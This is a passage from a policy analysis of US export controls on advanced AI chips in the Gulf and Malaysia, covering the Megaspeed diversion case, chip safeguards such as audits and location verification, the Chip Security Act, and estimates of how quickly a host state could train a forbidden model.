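| Buyer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| Malaysian company renting most of the chips to Chinese companies | Disputed | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |
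| Subsidiary of an American company with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report monthly |

Case-by-case review has no default outcome, so a Malaysian company now starts from a weaker position than Humain. BIS considers national security, the strength of the host's own export controls and how well the host cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For shipments to American-owned sites, the monthly reports must name the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. The reports arrive after the shipment but give BIS a running count of the chips.

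The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security may add countries to the list, and the Commerce Department warned that it could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion or downgrade their export-control status. Malaysia had already begun to respond. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the country's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia enforces this well, it could detect missing chips sooner than is possible from American records, because it can compare imports with the electricity each site uses.

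BIS previously had a more uniform approach, the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let it approve an operator in advance, subject to demanding compliance measures, to receive chips without separate licences. Humain was not on the programme's list in October 2025. Holland & Knight explain that the November rule abolished the programme along with the AI Diffusion Rule. Operators now face conditions that depend on their country, their owners and any private deal with the US government.

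### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the best available test of what happens under light conditions. The company started in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) puts its purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years and reports that it runs data centres in Malaysia. At an assumed cost of $45,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, nearly three times the number authorised for Humain.

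Megaspeed is accused mainly of diverting chips to China. The company denies this and says it complies with US export controls. If investigators prove that chips went to China, that would be a clear breach of US law.

Megaspeed could also have broken the rules without moving chips out of Malaysia, because from November 2023 its suppliers needed licences if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese gaming business, so its parent might be Chinese, but a spin-off may have new owners. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* names its owner as Swiftdata, another company that the United States has blacklisted.

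Renting computing time to Chinese companies is the hardest case, because its legality before November 2026 is disputed. Megaspeed could have kept every chip in Malaysia and still given Chinese developers much of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them.

Megaspeed's financing shows that control can be harder to trace than ownership. In 2024 Megaspeed borrowed money through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral, according to the Financial Times report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. A check on ownership alone could miss the loan because a lender is not a parent company, but Apex might have gained a claim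 on the chips if Speedmatrix had defaulted. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that the US decision to blacklist it was a mistake.

### How long the response took

US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to a joint Commerce and Justice Department statement reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal case.

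The reason for the handover is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated suspected smuggling for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

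The case became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times published a finding by American intelligence officials about Alice Huang, who had been an executive at Megaspeed. They believed that she was working for Chinese intelligence and was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as Lau and colleagues recount. China calls the spying accusation groundless. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The affair is therefore established by his own admission, while the claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence remains an allegation.

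BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November. A week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, to the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence for US-controlled goods. The same day, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors. Huang was due to testify before House and Senate committees in early December. Nvidia has also said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

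BIS presumes that any licence application involving a company on the Entity List should fail, though being listed does not prove that the company has committed a crime. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official in the Biden administration, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. BIS had left out Footnote 4, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and factories in Taiwan make most Nvidia chips.

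Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. This seems right for the most powerful chips, so the omission in the Megaspeed blacklisting matters mainly for weaker ones.

The government's slowness is the more serious problem. At least 22 months passed between the start of the investigation and the listing. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list about 17 months before the listing. The example in the first section allowed four months for a response. An agreement on AI development could not rely on a process that takes five times as long, especially when the listing restricts only future supplies.

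Light conditions explain at most part of the delay, since investigators need evidence and the ownership requirement already existed on paper. But a licence would have given BIS a declared owner, site and quantity to check before billions of dollars of hardware arrived. The monthly reports now required for American-owned sites would have given it at least a count.

Washington's policy on Chinese access has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records released in November by Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, including 75,000 for Alibaba, by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. These chips were weaker than the GB300, but a host asked to police Chinese customers could reasonably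 wonder how long Washington will keep the same policy.

### The hosts compared

The licence requirement for large-scale computing for Chinese-owned companies applies in every host below, in addition to the conditions listed.

| Host | Legal basis in December 2026 | Operators | Chips confirmed | Main conditions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No licence for approved entities; licence with presumption of approval for others | G42, Core42 and American companies | Equivalent of at least 21,500 A100s, by Microsoft's account | Final recipient and all end users must be exempt | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42; none stated for other exempt recipients |
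| Saudi Arabia | Licence with presumption of approval | Humain; Amazon at its planned AI Zone | Some AMD systems running, by the companies' account; no confirmed total | Security and reporting requirements, details unpublished | Licences generally last four years; BIS may revoke them sooner |
| Malaysia | Licence with case-by-case review; American-owned companies exempt | Local and foreign cloud companies, including Megaspeed | No confirmed total | Terms of each licence; monthly reports on exempt shipments | None for the exemption; licences generally last four years |
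| Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Same as Malaysia | Local and foreign cloud companies | No confirmed total | Same as Malaysia | Same as Malaysia |
| India | No licence for companies without a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Local and foreign cloud companies | No confirmed total | None specific to India | None |

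## What do the security conditions require, and what can they detect?

The November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain carry security and reporting conditions, but the details are not public, and nobody has confirmed the stricter terms that observers expected for Humain. G42 says its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, meets American requirements, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the terms. It is also unclear whether the 2025 conditions cover the chips that G42 has been allowed to buy without a licence since July 2026.

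Published American rules are a guide to what security conditions can achieve. The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the Data Center Validated End User programme in autumn 2024. Applicants described their owners, customers and security, and accepted on-site reviews by US officials. Those approved did not need separate export licences, as JD Supra explains.

In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the programme and made it part of a worldwide licensing system. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to give large clusters of chips to companies and countries that accepted security measures. A company from a close ally that met the highest standards could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country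 that was not a close ally, which would have limited how much a single host could seize.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS never enforced it, so there is no record of how well its safeguards worked.

### Audits and inventories

An audit starts with a list of serial numbers for every chip that should be in the building. The auditor visits, chooses some racks, reads the numbers and compares them with the list. This is the most direct way to catch diversion, and the auditor does not have to check every chip. Suppose 270 of the 27,000 chips that Humain plans to install, or 1 percent, had gone missing. An auditor who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

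The calculation assumes that the auditor, not the operator, picks the racks, and that the auditor is allowed into the building. The host controls the border and the building, so it can refuse a visit, although a refusal would be a warning sign.

How quickly audits reveal diversion depends on how often they take place. With audits every six months, chips diverted the day after one would go unnoticed for almost six months. The example in the first section allowed two months for detection, which an auditor could guarantee only by visiting at least every two months.

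Nvidia itself plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still where they should be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It has not disclosed how it would enforce this or what penalties a customer would face. Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping its customers, so its inspections would be more convincing if BIS saw the results directly.

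Under the January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China, BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of the chips before shipment and confirm that they are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. This stops an exporter from passing off a better chip as a weaker one, but the test can't detect what happens after delivery.

### Location verification

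Location verification could replace some visits with an automated measurement. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

The limit comes from the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. If t is the time between question and reply, and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the chip satisfies

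d ≤ c × t / 2

A signal can travel at most 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. If the server gets a reply from the chip within that time, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways.

The true distance is usually much shorter. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. If the chip also takes 2 milliseconds to prepare its answer, the limit falls to 800 km, and the true distance is usually shorter still because cables rarely run in a straight line. But a verifier who wants certainty should use the 1,500 km limit, because a radio link can be faster than fibre and the verifier may not know how quickly the chip computed its answer.

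Even the loose limit can be useful. China is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so if a server in the city receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in China. That reply time would not rule out Iran, whose coast is less than 300 km away. Ruling out Iran would take a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, which requires a server close to the data centre and a good connection.

Timing a chip's replies to a server can confirm that the chip is nearby, but it cannot prove that the chip has been moved away. A busy network can delay the reply even from a chip in the next building.

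Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles, or 32 km. At the speed of light, a timing error of a fifth of a millisecond moves the limit by that much. An accuracy of 32 km is enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Iran, but not a G42 data centre from a military one across the road.

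Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on each server, which collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, a cryptographic check also confirms that the hardware is genuine and its configuration unaltered.

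On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Core42 and Humain may fall into this group, but a government ministry that bought chips for its own use presumably would not.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly as many as Megaspeed alone may have bought. As TecnoAndroid points out, that number measures how widely customers use the tool, not whether it catches diversion. To show whether it does, Nvidia would have to publish tests of whether the software detects chips that someone has deliberately moved.

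The time to detection depends on how often the server requests a reply and how long the verifier waits before treating a missing reply as suspicious. The verifier waits because chips also stop replying when they fail or when engineers switch them off. If the server sends a request every hour and the operator has two weeks to repair a chip that stops replying, a missing chip triggers an alarm after about two weeks, which is much faster than relying on a six-monthly audit.

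Location verification can detect chips being moved across borders, and perhaps between cities, but it gives almost no warning that a host has started using the chips for its own purposes. A chip in Abu Dhabi would reply to a location check just as quickly whether it was recommending films or training a forbidden model, and whether the tenant was in Dubai or Shenzhen. The same would be true if soldiers had replaced G42's engineers.

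### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, statements by the companies themselves, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. Any one of these would be enough.

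These options vary widely in strength. A timed signal could reveal a missing chip within days, but an operator's signed statement reveals nothing until somebody checks it. The law's effect would therefore depend largely on the department's choice.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the deadlines in the March text. Commerce would have a year after enactment to require a basic mechanism and to set up reporting of failures and tampering, up from 180 days for each in the May 2025 version. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more after the assessment to require them, if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanism might not arrive until December 2027 and the stronger ones until late 2030, though the department could move faster.

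Rehman also objects that the text provides for "periodic" inspections, which need not be a surprise. An operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it, so nuclear inspectors combine scheduled visits with random or short-notice ones. A fixed schedule limits how long a violation can last, while surprise visits make violations between scheduled ones risky. Rehman says she has no legal training, but this point does not require any. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations, because the word "periodic" does not forbid them.

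More important for breakout, the March text would require the mechanism to verify only whether a chip had been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", meaning countries such as China. If the Emirati army took over G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, the chips would not have gone to such a destination, so the mechanism could work perfectly and raise no alarm. The duty also seems to apply only to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, so chips that reached the Gulf earlier might escape it unless their owners moved them.

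One optional provision would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman also recommends making it compulsory. This seems right, because a treaty on AI would need a starting inventory of chips, and inspectors could build one far more easily from shipment records than by reconstructing it years later.

Chip makers have questioned whether tracking works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been more positive in private. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond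 to the magazine's request for comment.

Nvidia's decision on Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement, because a company would be unlikely to impose a tool on its customers if it thought tracking was technically impossible. As far as the public can tell, though, "untested" is still a fair description. The bill would require verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

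By early December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed little. But negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

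### Who may use the chips?

To catch forbidden tenants, the data centre checks who owns each company that asks to rent chips. It traces ownership up to the ultimate parent and looks for owners in restricted countries. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of these checks, according to the National Law Review. If a data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, such as a Chinese company renting through a reseller.

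A good check stops a forbidden tenant before it uses any chips. If the check misses the tenant, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone reviews the file, perhaps years later. Checking ownership also does not reveal every form of control, as the loan to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary showed.

BIS asks for more in its January policy on China. An applicant must describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and list remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or several other places. These are some of the most detailed conditions that BIS has published, and they apply to weaker chips going to the United States' main rival. No comparable set of conditions is public for the Gulf.

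The November rule requires a licence once Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about 760 H100s in a data centre. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the same threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, presumably Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast as H100s. Morrison Foerster say that computing power at several sites counts together if the sites share work as a single system.

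The threshold measures how much computing power a tenant can reach at one time, not how many operations the tenant performs. At the rate used in the first section, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10^24 operations, which is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Over a year they would perform 24 times as many. BIS set its threshold to keep Chinese companies away from very large clusters, so leaving out total operations is not a mistake in the rule. But a treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations could not use the same threshold, because a tenant could exceed that limit without needing a licence.

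Nvidia's own limit is much looser than the BIS rule. The company told data centre operators in November that non-Chinese companies must provide 51 percent of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. If business is proportional to chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit. The BIS rule would require a licence at about 760.

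After the contract is signed, usage logs can show which account used which chips, when and for how long, so they can reveal a tenant that rents far more than it declared. An automatic alert could flag this within minutes. If the operator instead sends the supplier a monthly summary, a 15-day training run could finish before anyone outside the company has read about it. Because the logs come from the operator, they are least useful when the operator itself violates the conditions.

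### Limits on resale

The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to control tenants and resale together. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the final recipient in certain transactions had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the United States and 18 allies and partners. Renting out computing power counted as a transfer. For shipments above 253 million units of processing performance, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

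Neither a certificate nor the general ban on moving chips to another country or owner without permission can detect a violation. Both help once another safeguard has found one, because the company can no longer claim that it did not know the rule. A supplier needs audits or location checks to learn about illegal resale quickly.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The legal basis for controlling tenants is weaker than the basis for controlling shipments. In earlier guidance, BIS said its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS issued its rule before the bill became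 law.

BIS bases its claim that the restriction already existed on a 2023 rule, which covered chips exported to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the earlier text did not expressly include renting computing power to such a company. The agency's own guidance makes this objection persuasive. A data centre operator would therefore have a serious argument against the new rule in court, and because a judge may suspend the rule, it is a poor basis for a long-term agreement.

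The AI Overwatch Act could remove much of this doubt. The bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, and includes provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions on this subject. Like the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act was due to become part of the defence bill, whose final text was not yet public on 4 December.

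Even with a firm legal basis, the provisions would address only forbidden tenants with Chinese owners. A customer check that looks for Chinese ownership would not detect an Emirati ministry that trained a model beyond a treaty's limit.

### Guards, staff and equipment

Physical security means fences, locked racks, cameras and controls on who enters the building. It makes diversion harder, and a camera can reveal the removal of chips as it happens if someone outside the operator's control is watching. If the footage goes only to the operator or the host's police, the supplier may not learn of a secret removal, though it would hardly need cameras to notice an open seizure.

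Rules about staff address less visible violations. An operator can check the background of its administrators and require two people to approve sensitive actions. It can also divide the work so that nobody can both change the system and delete the record of the change. How much the supplier learns depends on who employs the staff. An American engineer at a Microsoft data centre in the Emirates could tell headquarters about a strange instruction the same day, whereas the staff at Humain's planned AI factories would work for a company that the Saudi state controls.

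Fast detection matters most for model theft. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 13 minutes. No audit or monthly report could catch that in time. The operator would have to monitor outgoing data continuously and restrict who can read the file.

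The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The November 2026 rule removed that control, as Holland & Knight note. American companies still have strong commercial reasons to protect their models in the Gulf, but they no longer have this legal duty.

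Excluding Chinese equipment is also meant mainly to prevent theft and spying. Network equipment carries the data that passes between chips, and its maker may supply updates for years. If a rival government can pressure the maker, the supplier may not want that maker's equipment near a valuable model. Microsoft's agreement with G42 reportedly included such a condition, and observers expected one for Humain. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the equipment in the building with an approved list. The condition blocks one route for theft, but it doesn't detect theft by other routes or stop the host from seizing the chips.

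The times below are estimates based on how each safeguard works, not results of trials.

| Safeguard | Main violation | Time to reveal it | Where required or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit with inventory | Diversion | Up to the full gap between visits | 2024 validated end-user programme; option in the Chip Security Act |
| Location verification | Diversion to another country or city | Hours to weeks, depending on the time allowed for repairs | Nvidia's overseas neocloud customers; option in the Chip Security Act |
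| Customer checks | Forbidden tenants | Before use begins, or at the next review | November 2026 rule; H200-class exports to China |
| Usage logs | Forbidden tenants and undeclared use | Minutes with automatic alerts; a month or more with monthly reports | Expected for Humain, but unconfirmed |
| Limits on resale | Diversion | No detection without another safeguard | US export regulations; AI Diffusion Rule |
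| Physical and staff security | Diversion, theft of models, seizure | The same day if staff or cameras report to the supplier | H200-class exports to China (physical security) |
| Exclusion of Chinese equipment | Theft of models | At the next equipment check; no direct detection of theft | Microsoft's agreement with G42, according to press reports |

### Catching a forbidden training run

None of these safeguards would reliably reveal that a host had trained a forbidden model on chips kept at their declared location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), explains why detecting such training is harder than tracking hardware. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared job was what the operator claimed and that the resulting model obeyed the rules. They would also have to show that known data centres did no undeclared work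 and that no hidden data centres existed. Audits and location checks help mainly with hidden data centres, because chips that stay at their declared location cannot be used in a hidden one.

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to check how chips are used. Security features inside a chip could record traces of its work for confidential analysis. Separate devices could read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Power meters could reveal discrepancies, such as a data centre drawing full power while its logs show that half the chips are idle. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run on chips they trust and see whether they get the same result.

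The separate devices have an advantage for the Gulf because engineers could add some of them to chips already in place. But Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around both chip-based and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. Tenants would also need proof that the devices did not leak their models or data. A company such as OpenAI would be reluctant to let Emirati or Chinese inspectors read the traffic between its chips.

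The proposed methods are also meant for larger projects than the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations implies. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but by the estimate in the first section, 1,600 H100s could reach the limit in about a week. A treaty with such a low limit would need either faster checks or a cap on how many chips an operator could connect without continuous monitoring.

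People are the most readily available source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. They admit that nobody knows how effective these would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. At a site with American operators and tenants, a host would have to hide a forbidden training run from foreign engineers who use the same machines every day. At a site run by the host's own company or army, the supplier might have to rely on a few citizens willing to report their own government.

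## How quickly could a host turn the chips to its own use?

A host could train a forbidden model on the chips on its soil in three ways. It could use chips that its own government or companies lawfully control, quietly use capacity meant for tenants, or openly seize a foreign company's site. With the same number of chips, the training run would take equally long in each case, but the host's preparation time and the warning other governments would get both vary widely.

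### How long the training run takes

The first section gave the length of a run as C / (N × p × u). The estimate here sets the number of chips, N, at 35,000, the number of GB300s that Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 at 360 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and that developers seldom use in training. Verda, which sells cloud computing, gives 180 × 10^15 without sparsity, so each chip's peak speed, p, is 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. The estimate also assumes that the chips achieve 35 percent of their peak (u), because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

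For C, Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That gives

5 × 10^26 / (35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 190 days

In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest estimate of training compute was for Grok 4, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the table below includes a run ten times larger than Grok 4's. It also includes a smaller run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives as a speculative figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

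| Size of run (operations) | 6,000 chips | 35,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 2 days | 9 hours | 38 minutes |
| 1.5 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4 | 11 months | 57 days | 4 days |
| 5 × 10^26, Grok 4 | 3 years | 190 days | 13 days |
| 5 × 10^27 | 30 years | 5 years | 4 months |

The 500,000 chips are the reported yearly ceiling for the Emirates. The 6,000 are the Nvidia B300s that Humain planned to install for its own cloud service in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). In the table, they are assumed to be as fast as GB300s.

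A sensible government would not start the five-year run. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research showing that the computation needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. If that continued, a host could wait 16 months, train an equally capable model with a quarter of the operations, and finish in about half the time, including the wait. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses trends in algorithms, hardware and budgets to estimate how long a run is worth continuing.

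The 13-day figure is also unrealistic because large clusters break down constantly, and most training software stops the whole job when one chip fails. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster trains for only 44 percent of the time. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 500,000 would fail every 3.6 minutes and make almost no progress. Meta wrote software that restarts only the affected group of chips while the others keep training, which raised training time to 80 percent on a cluster of about 98,000. A host would have to write similar software or use fewer chips.

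### What the calculation leaves out

The times in the table are lower bounds on breakout time for runs of those sizes, because they exclude any time before the run starts and assume that it works the first time. Developers normally use a great deal of computing power to work out what to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A host that divided its computing power the same way would need more than 380 days on 35,000 chips, rather than 190.

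Computing power does not make up for missing know-how. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data in its initial training than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about Meta, which seemed to struggle in 2025 despite plentiful chips and data because it had too few leading researchers. A Gulf state can offer high salaries, but a researcher who would move to Abu Dhabi for a lawful project might refuse to help break a treaty.

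Experience in handling failures can save a lot of training time, as Meta's history shows. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 chips, dealing with failures took up 56 percent of the training time, according to a review cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues lost only 3 to 5 percent on a recent job with about 32,000 chips. If a host's engineers lost the same share of time as Meta's did on OPT-175B, the 190-day run would take about 430 days.

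The host could save time by starting from a model whose developer has published the weights. It could also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and takes a fraction of the usual computation. Abecassis and colleagues say that most of the data for frontier models is already public, although labels written by experts are expensive and usually private. Matching an existing model could therefore take far less than the 190 days needed for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

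The three ways of getting at the chips compare as follows:

| What the host needs | Chips it lawfully controls | Capacity meant for tenants | Seized foreign site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Immediate | Immediate for the operator, but only over what it can hide | The building in a day, a working cluster later |
| Staff | Engineers in place; researchers scarce | A few trusted administrators | Foreign engineers leave |
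| Software | Installed and running | Running, but the logs would need falsifying | The owner may lock or erase it |
| Data | Mostly public | Mostly public | Mostly public, plus anything tenants left unencrypted |
| Model weights | Open-weight models | Tenants' models, unless encrypted | Tenants' models, unless encrypted or erased |
| Power | From the host's own grid | Already on, though meters may show extra use | From the host's own grid |

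### Chips the host already controls

Emirati government agencies and the Saudi state company Humain would already control any chips they had bought themselves. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's cloud service already runs on B300 chips and handles work for the Saudi government, so Saudi officials use those chips as ordinary customers.

Electricity supply would not delay a Gulf host. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Gulf energy as abundant and cheap, and the 35,000 chips would draw only about 70 megawatts. A Saudi state fund is lending Humain up to 1.4 billion riyals, about $370 million, for substations and grid connections that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

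A host with the chips would still need a research team, but it can assemble one openly because training a large model is legal today. Leber and colleagues write that Gulf officials wanted the best chips partly so that firms like G42 and Humain could train their own frontier models. If such a firm had already built its team when a treaty took effect, the training run would take up nearly all of its breakout time.

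The treaty in the earlier example allowed two months for detection and four for response, which would end about a week before a 190-day run finished. If the treaty instead set a limit of 10^24 operations, a run could reach it within a day, and the response would come too late. A treaty with a limit that low could let a host keep 35,000 chips under its own control only if something prevented the run from starting.

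### Capacity meant for tenants

An operator loyal to the host could also train models on machines that are idle or that tenants have reserved. It would have to hide the work from customers, colleagues and inspectors, which limits the number of chips it could use. A tenant that pays for 1,000 chips will probably notice if it gets 900.

Spare machines are easier for a host to take. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on the Delta AI supercomputer and projected that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. At a site with 35,000 chips, a 10 percent reserve is 3,500 chips. Those chips would take five years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, but less than four days to reach 10^24 operations.

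The operator could also hide diverted servers among routine breakdowns. Meta's 32,000-chip training job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server held eight chips. An operator could report a few healthy servers as broken every day without arousing much suspicion, as long as nobody compared its repair records with its power use.

New sites might offer larger blocks of idle chips. EnterpriseAM reports that Nebius, which rents out AI computing, has signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 megawatts at a planned Saudi campus and would take up the capacity in stages from the last quarter of 2027. Someone else could use any chips that arrived before Nebius was ready for them. Humain says it wants customers to commit before it builds, which would leave fewer chips idle. Another company, DataVolt, will own and operate the site, so Humain could not use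 the machines there without DataVolt's help.

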